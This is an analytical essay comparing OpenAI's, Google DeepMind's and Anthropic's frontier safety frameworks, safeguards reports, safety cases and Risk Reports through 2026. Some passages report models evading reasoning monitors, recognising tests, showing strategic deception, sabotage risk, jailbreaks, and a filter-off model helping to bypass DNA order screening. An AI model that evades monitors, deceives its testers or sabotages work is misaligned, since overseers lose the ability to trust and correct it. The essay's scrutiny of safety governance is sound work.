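OpenAI planned its safeguards for both malicious users and harmful actions the model takes on its own. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters check the conversation, and a new monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it mid-task, though OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI says it put mitigations in place for them.

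Far fewer users had access to Astra's riskiest abilities than to the model itself. Vetted defenders use a setting called Daybreak Blue, which was at first open only to a small group. In OpenAI's tests on tasks that involve writing a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 92% under Daybreak Blue and 2.4% under the ordinary setting.

OpenAI says that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened these protections. This is the clearest case in its record of a determination affecting a launch, and OpenAI announced the provisional finding nearly four weeks before the release, so it did not invent the reason afterwards. However, OpenAI gave no original launch date, so outsiders can't measure the delay, and some of the lost time was due to the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a different model. Because of the break-in, OpenAI had already stopped certain training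 for two weeks, and held back some larger runs until 28 August.

### From GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra

On 22 September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Each passed two of the four biology marks for High, and OpenAI treated both as High in biology and cybersecurity, as it had their predecessors. It gave them the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6, which is how the framework is supposed to work for routine releases.

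Less than two months later, OpenAI found that both of its new models met the Critical level, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Previously, only the flagship had met it. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to outsiders that reached High in AI self-improvement, which means it helps each OpenAI researcher about as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. An internal model may have reached that level earlier.

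The framework requires only security controls at that level, but OpenAI also increased its monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, credited OpenAI with admitting the result "rather than dodging", but did not expect the measures to be enough if it mattered most. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. OpenAI also tightened both models' refusals after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well.

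OpenAI is preparing for a Critical finding in biology as well. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) picks out several new tests. In one, which OpenAI describes as exploratory, the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. In another, it runs a simulated laboratory.

The best evidence of a safeguard changing before launch comes from an outside group, SecureBio. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access on 26 October and tested versions including one with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. SecureBio asked that version for help getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. It refused 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them with the filters off. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every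 request. The model went on sale on 17 November.

Ordinary users were never exposed, because the versions with full safeguards refused throughout. The fix matters when a jailbreak defeats the filters or OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer. OpenAI's own staff might have caught the fault in time, but a tester with access has described, with dates, what it found and what changed. The public knows less than that about any internal report.

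### What OpenAI published, and GPT-4.1

OpenAI publishes the substance of its reports in system cards and keeps the full reports internal. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI calls its chapter on safeguards "a public summary of our internal Safeguards Report" and says the full version has details that could help attackers. The card covers the capability findings in a separate chapter. Anthropic went further at least once by publishing a redacted Safeguards Report for Claude Opus 4.

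The cards also give little detail about how OpenAI made the decision. For o3, OpenAI wrote that the SAG "determined" the result. For Astra, it wrote that the internal report informed the SAG's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient. The Astra wording is closer to the framework's procedure and suggests that the SAG and the leadership agreed, but OpenAI did not state what the SAG had recommended or whether it attached conditions.

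OpenAI can also change a card after launch. Six days after releasing Astra, it added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. A reader who wants to know what information the executives had needs the first version of the card, which only summarizes it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card on 14 April 2025, one day before it adopted Version 2. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT a month later, it published some safety scores on a new web page, and its head of safety systems argued that the model was no more intelligent than o3 and introduced no new ways of using it. Both points are reasonable grounds for a shorter assessment, but weaker grounds for launching without a system card, because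 whether a model counts as "frontier" is itself a judgement about its abilities. The launch announcement gave GPT-4.1's scores on tests of coding and general knowledge, but outsiders had no card with results on safety or dangerous capabilities.

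## Google DeepMind's safety case reviews and published model reports

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, does not write a paired capability report and safeguards report as Anthropic and OpenAI do. It writes a safety case only when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google's term for a capability threshold. A safety case argues that safeguards have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and someone inside the company must approve it before the model's general release. Google also publishes reports on how some of its models performed in the framework's tests. These resemble system cards more than the internal documents that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI use to make decisions.

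### How the review works

Google sets an alert threshold somewhat below each CCL. Once a model crosses it, that model or a later version could reach the CCL before staff next run the tests. Staff therefore study how close the model is to that level and draw up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards.

If staff conclude that the model has reached the critical capability level (CCL), they must also write a safety case. They test the safeguards by attacking them, estimate how likely misuse is and how much damage it would do, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Since September 2025, they have also been able to cite the scale of the release, or that a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Reviewers then decide whether the case is adequate. After release, staff send any material changes to the case back for review.

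A model below every CCL doesn't need a safety case, because the framework treats its risk as acceptable. The earlier finding that a model is below the CCLs is therefore important, but Google doesn't specify who makes it. Anthropic's 2024 policy, by contrast, required a written argument for this finding.

### Who approves a safety case

Google DeepMind introduced safety case reviews in version 2.0 of its framework, on 4 February 2025. The announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), said that a model's safety case would be reviewed and that general availability would follow "only if it is approved". Google has revised this rule twice since then.

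| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs an approved safety case at a CCL | general availability | external release, and large-scale internal use at the AI research CCLs | external release, and high-risk internal use at the AI research CCLs |
| Who approves it | "appropriate corporate governance body" | "appropriate governance function" | "appropriate governance function" |
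| Bodies named | three councils, for response plans | none | none |
| Lower thresholds | none | none | Tracked Capability Levels |

No version of the framework names who approves safety cases. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) named three councils that might approve response plans: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. It listed them with "such as" and "and/or", so readers could not tell which council would decide. One of them may also have been meant to approve safety cases, but this is not stated.

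Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, dropped the councils. Version 3.1, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), added a one-paragraph governance section. In it, Google describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews, but doesn't name a committee or an executive.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the AI governance research group GovAI, welcomes most of the update but calls this section thin, pointing out that readers still don't know who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. At Anthropic and OpenAI, outsiders at least know that the chief executive is answerable for a bad decision. Google could name the senior post responsible, even if it doesn't want to revise a public policy whenever it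 reorganises its committees.

### Which uses of a model need approval

The changes to the review's scope are mostly improvements. Version 2.0 required an approved safety case before "general availability". On a narrow reading, Google could have offered a dangerous model to the public as a preview or an experiment without one. Version 3.0 closed this gap by covering all external deployments.

In version 3.0, Google also extended the review to "large scale" use inside the company. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that a model able to speed up AI research can be dangerous before any customer has it, because Google's own developers are likely to build it into their work. In version 3.1, Google changed "large scale" to "high-risk" use, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research. The new wording is a better test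 because a few engineers using a model to write security software could do more damage than thousands of employees using it to draft emails.

Google also removed version 2.0's statement that a response plan might put deployment or further development on hold until adequate safeguards were ready. Later versions still require approval for release, but they no longer mention pausing development. To continue developing a model that has reached a CCL, Google needs only adequate security for the weights. It recommends a security level for each CCL but may accept a lower one if, for example, other companies protect similar models no better.

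Version 3.1 allows an exception for small releases: Google may give a model to a few trusted testers without a full capability assessment if the governance function accepts the remaining risk.

### Tracked Capability Levels

In version 3.1, Google added a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". A model that reaches a TCL doesn't need a safety case, but it needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, and the unnamed governance function has to approve it.

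Google has set two TCLs so far. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is nearly identical to the CCL, apart from the level of harm. The GovAI commentary objects that Google doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Staff therefore have a lot of freedom to decide whether a model that helps with weapons needs a safety case.

The other TCL covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it is good enough at understanding its own situation and evading basic oversight that Google cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Google DeepMind made this ability a CCL in version 2.0, then described that section as "illustrative only" in version 3.0. Google now has firmer duties, although the ability is in a lower tier. It must assess the risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk internal use, and add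 safeguards if the risk is unacceptable.

Google dropped the next level up, which was for models that could undermine control even while a monitor read their written reasoning. That threshold would be more useful now than when Google wrote it, because this kind of monitoring worked poorly on GPT-6 Astra.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over Google's safety reporting was about a missing model card, Google's name for a system card. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model and published no card with it. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. In 2023, Google and other companies had agreed to publish reports on significant new public models. Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that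 it had already tested the model for safety.

Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called it meager and worrisome, and compared it in length and detail to Meta's card for Llama 4, which had also drawn criticism. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, Google said that it publishes one detailed technical report per model family and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Under this practice, the public could use a preview for months before seeing the full report.

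In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 UK parliamentarians had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the commitments it made in Seoul. The letter was organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, and its signatories asked the company to publish its safety evaluations on a set timeline. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

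That reply doesn't answer the main complaint, that the public could not see the results when the model came out. Whether Google broke the Seoul pledge is debatable, since the pledge asks for public transparency but sets no deadline. Launching with no report at all is harder to reconcile with the 2023 promise, especially when Google was advertising the model as its best. Calling the model experimental made little difference to the risk, because the public could already use it.

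The missing information was relevant because Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), though Google found that it had not reached the critical capability level (CCL). The determination had no visible effect on the release. In September, Google extended its rule from general availability to all external deployments. This addressed a similar problem, but there is no evidence that the letter caused the change.

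### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: the closest call

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on hard problems, came closer to a CCL. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, dated 1 August 2025, reported that the model had reached the alert thresholds for both cyberattacks and weapons, and that Google could not rule out that it had reached the weapons CCL. By November, the company had written that further analysis "confirmed that the CCL was not met".

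Anthropic and OpenAI had faced the same kind of doubt about Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, and had treated the models as over the threshold. Google says that in such cases it labels a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and protects it accordingly. If Google followed that practice for Deep Think, the model was one of the releases with added safeguards, although Google's November account doesn't list the safeguards it used for this model.

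Whether Google had to write a safety case is less clear. Version 2.0 required one for a model "reaching a CCL" and did not mention models that might have reached a CCL. Google has not published a safety case. It may have read the requirement strictly and added safeguards without a formal review, or it may have written a safety case and kept it internal.

Google also changed the definition of the weapons CCL before it published its final view. Under version 2.0, a model reached the level if it substantially increased a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. Under version 3.0, a model reaches it if its help to attackers with low to medium resources would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". This definition is closer to what matters but much harder to measure, because expected harm depends on how many people would try an attack and how far they would get,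 as well as on what the model knows.

Google also removed the numbers from other definitions in version 3.0. It had previously set its main cyber CCL at a tenfold reduction in the cost of a major attack, and had given a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example for one of its AI research levels. Version 3.0 has no equivalent of an earlier CCL for models that could cheaply automate attacks on poorly defended organisations.

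### What Google found in Gemini 3 Pro

The November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro is 25 pages long and much more informative than a typical model card. Google concluded that the model had reached no CCL:

| Area | Main result | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | accurate and sometimes usable answers, but too little new or complete detail | not reached |
| Cyberattacks | solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, and none of 13 newer ones | reached |
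| Manipulation | changed people's views more than flashcards did, but no more than Gemini 2.5 Pro | not reached |
| AI research | better than Gemini 2.5 on two tasks, but a low overall score | not reached |
| Stealth and situational awareness | solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 awareness challenges | exploratory, with no rule for accepting the risk |

The cyber result was the closest. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from six for Gemini 2.5 models. Each challenge tests one difficult step in an attack, such as exploiting a known flaw, and counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 75 attempts. On two of the 11, the model found a shortcut that made the task slightly easier, but Google counted them anyway to be cautious.

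Google then cleared the model based mainly on its results on the 13 newer challenges, which simulate attacks from start to finish. It described these results as preliminary. They are good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out a complex attack alone, but the CCL concerns how much a model helps human attackers. A skilled criminal could use the model for one hard step and do the rest without it. The older challenges measure that kind of help more directly, and the model solved nearly all of them. Google says cybersecurity experts reviewed the results and made the decision, but it doesn't explain how they weighed the two sets of challenges against each other.

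In biology, Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of questions on laboratory research, and about as well on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. But it stayed below the weapons alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. The new definition must account for at least part of this difference. Google called the revised framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

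Some evidence supports that view. Outside testers found that the model saved time for people with technical training but gave others minimal help and sometimes made them do worse. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial run by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices worked with several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's report doesn't give those results, so readers can't tell whether they supported the case for release.

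Google tested AI research ability with five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of engineering problems that take people several hours. It reasoned that a model with low scores on this narrow set was unlikely to be speeding up AI progress as a whole. This reasoning was plausible for Gemini 3 Pro, but the CCL for acceleration depends on whether AI "has been used" to speed up development. To check this directly, Google would have to measure AI's effect on its own research.

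Google didn't name any of the outside organisations that tested the model. They tested an earlier version, but Google says the final version was not materially more capable. Google reported that one set of testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google's own experts agreed that such behaviour could affect users in rare cases, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at stealth.

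Google launched Gemini 3 Pro with precautionary safeguards against cyber and weapons misuse. It had already deployed such safeguards for earlier models, so the determination did not visibly change the release. Google wrote only that the launch was "reviewed and approved through Google's internal decision making processes".

Google published less about the next model, and its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the previous model's card for the evaluation approach and known limitations. According to a summary of the same name by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, the model had also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, and the existing safeguards stayed in place. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed Gemini 3 Pro's report as its only full safety report.

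### Why the public has seen no safety case for a release

Google has not published a safety case of the kind its framework requires, a summary of one, or a record of an approval for any model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google found that none of these models reached a CCL. If that is right, it may have had nothing to publish, so the absence isn't evidence that Google skipped a review. However, outsiders have no example showing how demanding the review is or whether the reviewers ever reject a case.

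Google DeepMind researchers led by Mary Phuong did publish a safety case in 2025 on a narrower question. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. The framework instead requires a case that safeguards are strong enough for a model that is dangerous. Publication was still useful because other researchers could examine the argument and develop counterarguments.

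Google's framework does not commit to publishing safety cases or summaries of them, so the public may not see one even after a model reaches a CCL. Google says it aims to share information with governments if a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. A model that Google considers well protected would not meet that condition, although its safety case is the one outsiders would most want to check. Anthropic and OpenAI have each released at least a redacted version or a summary of one Safeguards Report.

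### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Google's strongest restriction so far was on Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026, the company said it would withhold the model, its most powerful, from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026) reports that selected cyber defenders and partners got access first, while Google did more safety and performance testing.

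On the scale of effects, this is narrower access and a delay for everyone else. The choice of cyber defenders as early users suggests that hacking ability was a large part of the concern, as it was with OpenAI's Astra earlier that month. But the mention of performance testing suggests that Argon may also have been unfinished, so the framework may not be the only reason for the limited release. The exception for trusted testers may have covered this first stage. If Google concluded that Argon had reached the cyber CCL, it would have needed an approved safety case before releasing the model more widely.

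Google published much more about Argon than about earlier models. On 13 October it posted Dragan and Popa's (2026) account of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers CCLs and TCLs, outside testing and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. A separate chapter examines how well the safeguards against cyber and weapons misuse cover harmful requests and resist jailbreaks. With this chapter, the public report includes much of what a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report would contain together.

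The AI research section also fits the framework better than Gemini 3 Pro's. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its research from AI, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. These findings suggest that Argon was below the AI research CCLs, which require a substantial acceleration of AI progress or the full automation of a research team's work. The findings rest on Google's knowledge of its own laboratories, which outsiders cannot check from a benchmark score.

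On 28 October, Google announced another model, Gemini 4 Carbon. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it the company's strongest model and advertised "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list ordered by date, has no card for Carbon between Argon's, dated 13 October, and the next entry, dated 5 November. Google may have covered Carbon in another document. If it did not, it repeated the problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro, this time with a model it was promoting for its cybersecurity abilities.

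## Anthropic's change to company-wide Risk Reports in 2026

Anthropic wrote Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports for sixteen months. In February 2026 it replaced both with the Risk Report. Every few months, Anthropic uses this report to assess the risk from all its models together and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. In the same revision of its safety framework, Anthropic dropped its general promise to hold a model back until its safeguards were adequate.

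### The sabotage reports

Anthropic tried out the new format before its policy required it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the company's models, mainly Claude Opus 4, might do serious damage on their own initiative. They described the work as practice for duties that the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) might later impose. They found a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that such actions would substantially contribute to a later catastrophe.

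Outsiders could see more of this exercise than of any Capability Report. Anthropic published the report in October 2025, together with an internal review and an independent one by METR. Anthropic (2025) cut some passages from the public version but showed them to METR and to technical staff across the company. It also asked METR and its own stress-testing team whether the cuts were appropriate. The report came too late to affect the launch of Opus 4, which had been on sale since May.

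Anthropic wrote its second sabotage report because it no longer wanted to rely only on judgements about whether a model had reached a capability threshold. The policy at the time required Anthropic to write a case on the risk of a model pursuing its own goals if the model could do an entry-level researcher's job. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold. However, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It therefore did much of the work that reaching the threshold would have required.

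By sabotage, Anthropic means that a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them, or with people's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. A model that helps with safety research could alter the results, for example. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 has four main steps:

1. Experience with earlier models, and the way Anthropic trains them, give little reason to expect dangerous goals.
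2. Tests of the model's behaviour found no such goals.
3. The model could not have fooled those tests.
4. The model is poor at planning without visible reasoning and at finishing long tasks, so it would struggle to carry out a complex plot.

Most of the argument depends on the third step, because a clean test result is weak evidence if a model can detect a test and behave well only during it. Anthropic again rated the risk very low but not negligible. Two weeks later it used the same four steps in its first Risk Report.

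### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on 24 February 2026. In its introduction, Anthropic described the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It argued that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

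The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is largest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including hackers backed by leading states and the developer's own chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better red-teaming. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

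Anthropic sets out its own plans in more detail in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it promises to grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. By April, it had met two of these goals by launching its security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Both are easier than achieving a given level of security, so they are weak evidence of how the Roadmap will work when a goal is harder to meet. In October, Anthropic published a new Roadmap that covers the speed of AI development as well as the release of dangerous models. It plans a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

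### What a Risk Report has to contain

A Risk Report covers at least four dangers: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new and possibly worse ones, misaligned models in positions where they could do great harm, and very fast automated research. Anthropic no longer sets a threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons, which its 2024 policy covered, and still has none for cyberattacks.

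For each danger, staff describe how a disaster could happen, what the relevant models can do, which safeguards are in place and how well they work, then estimate the remaining risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, distinguishes marginal risk, which is what Anthropic's models add to the danger other developers already create, from absolute risk, which is what the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Under the absolute measure, a company can't call its conduct safe merely because others are just as dangerous.

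Staff must also explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks, a judgement that neither of the older reports included. A Capability Report could in principle fail if the model was not far enough below a threshold, and a Safeguards Report could fail if the safeguards did not meet a standard. A risk-benefit judgement has no such pass-or-fail test, so a company can accept a higher risk by claiming a larger benefit. Anthropic counts its own position at the front of the industry among the benefits.

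Anthropic must also report notable changes or lapses in its safeguards since the last report, missed Roadmap goals, and decisions to use risky models internally between reports. It must discuss whether those decisions still look reasonable.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of with each model. It still publishes system cards with its releases. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The same applies when it internally uses a model that poses significantly higher risks of misalignment or automated research, in which case it has 30 days to publish. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, is one such analysis.

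The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses the higher risk, not when staff begin to use it, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. In version 3.0, Anthropic also promised to cover internal models that posed a significantly greater risk of any of the four kinds. By version 3.4, Anthropic had dropped the weapons risks from this rule, but it must still cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

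### How the rules compare

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current in December. The table compares it with the rules it replaced.

| | Policy of October 2024 to February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion | a model notably more capable than the last one fully tested | every three to six months, plus analyses of single models |
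| Coverage | one model | all public models and some internal ones |
| Claim to defend | the model is far enough below the thresholds, or its safeguards meet a set standard | the remaining risk is at a stated level, and the benefits justify it |
| Doubt about a threshold | act as if the model had crossed it | no general rule |
| Who decides | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | the same two, plus the board and LTBT in one situation |
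| When the board and LTBT get the report | before the company moves forward | promptly after the executives approve it |
| What the public gets | a summary | the report itself, with redactions |
| Inadequate safeguards | restrict release and further training | delay only in certain competitive situations |

Under the old rules, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could object before a release went ahead, but executives can now proceed before either body has had a chance to object.

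The board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve a Risk Report when marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead. If Anthropic found that its models posed a high absolute risk but wanted to continue because other companies' models were just as dangerous, it would also have to publish what it knew about its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it had done to alert the public and press for regulation.

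This gives the two bodies more power than before in the case where an independent check matters most. But the executives write the argument, so they largely control whether that case arises. If they conclude that the absolute risk is low, or that the benefits alone justify the risk, they don't need anyone else's approval.

Anthropic also loosened its rule on internal criticism. In version 3.0, it promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each report, but in version 3.4 it promises only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". The changelog for version 3.1 lists a change in how Anthropic uses internal feedback. Anthropic's updates page does not mention that change, although it describes two other revisions and some "smaller edits for style and clarity".

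### What remains of the promise to hold back

Anthropic still promises to keep its existing safeguards, with protection at least as strong as ASL-3 against help with known chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. The change affects models that are dangerous in ways these safeguards don't cover.

For those, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which are models that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

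- If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but may not delay.

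None of these covers a close race against a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which case applies. In version 3.1 it added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and it now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

Anthropic also dropped the rule that made caution the default in doubtful cases, which had put Opus 4 under ASL-3. A Risk Report only has to discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold, though staff could still decide to be cautious.

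### Redactions and outside review

Anthropic can remove material from the public version of a Risk Report to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or people's privacy, among other reasons. Since a revision in July 2026, it has had to disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason. The same revision reduced employees' access to the unredacted report. Previously, every employee with regular clearance received it. Now at least 200 employees do, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share across a fast-growing company.

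The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and its redactions prevent a reader from meaningfully judging the conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly all of the report and publish their comments, including their view of the redactions. Anthropic must send the reviewers the report within a week of its going to the board and the LTBT, and then asks for their comments within 30 days. The executives may therefore make their decision long before the reviewers comment. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier and may later require this.

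In April 2026, Anthropic gave the LTBT the power to demand an outside review of any report and to approve the reviewers. The LTBT had not used this power by the August report. METR reviewed parts of both Risk Reports before any rule required it.

The requirement for outside review may soon apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, in a November securities filing, Anthropic declared it had met the threshold for automated research. However, Anthropic based this declaration on models it expects to build and on its overall rate of progress. Because the requirement applies to models that a report covers, Anthropic could argue that outside review is still optional.

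### How the thresholds moved

Anthropic rewrote two of the four thresholds within five months of adopting them. It had the most trouble with the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 removed the threshold for a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job, which had served as a warning point. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could do this. The removal had little practical effect, because every Risk Report now includes the case on misalignment that the old threshold would have required, and the ASL-3 security measures were already in place.

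Version 3.0 kept the other threshold, which was two years of AI progress in one year. Some readers thought this meant doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic explained in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress.

In July, Anthropic decided that AI would not meet the threshold if it doubled the pace of progress but only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, suppose a normal year brings a threefold gain from more computing power and a threefold gain from better methods, or ninefold growth in total. If computing power stopped growing, people working alone would achieve only a threefold gain in a year. AI tools that restored the ninefold gain would double the pace, since two threefold gains make a ninefold one, but overall progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and that progress in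 this case might well continue at the same rate.

That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means AI could be doing a very large part of the research before Anthropic has to declare anything. Anthropic partly addresses this with a second test, which a model meets if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost.

The change to the threshold for new weapons probably affected a finding. In February, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, produce weapons capable of far more harm than past catastrophes like COVID-19. Since May, it has covered models that can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic also widened the threshold in one respect, by requiring only that the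 harm be comparable to that of COVID-19.

In August, Anthropic reported that its models might provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under the February wording, the same evidence might have met the threshold, depending on how severe an attack the models could help with. The new wording is more precise and may track the danger better. But Anthropic changed it when its models were already close to the old threshold, so outsiders have good reason to suspect that the models' results influenced the change.

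### What the two Risk Reports concluded

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February and its second on 14 August. The second covers the company's models as of 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap the July revision allows.

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | very low but not negligible | low |
| Automated AI research | very low | low |
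| Known chemical and biological weapons | very low but not negligible | February rating corrected to low after a lapse in filters |
| New chemical and biological weapons | low, with substantial uncertainty | possible significant help to attackers, but below the new threshold |

The February report runs to about 100 pages, with about 45 on sabotage and only about five on automated research, even though Anthropic had just called the automated research threshold hard to rule out. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as able to do long software tasks to a high standard but far from able to fully automate research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

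Anthropic had cleared Claude Sonnet 4 on thin evidence in May 2025. The February report shows that it was still the most capable model Anthropic offered under ASL-2, and that Anthropic had since put every more capable model under ASL-3.

Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to deploy AI for good purposes, show other developers that safety practices are practical, and inform the world about AI. The February report covered these benefits in about four pages. It was an easy test of the new format because every risk was rated low or very low, so almost any benefit would be enough.

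By August the evidence was harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code that staff added to its products and internal systems. The company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests no longer registered improvements because the models already scored near the top. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by July.

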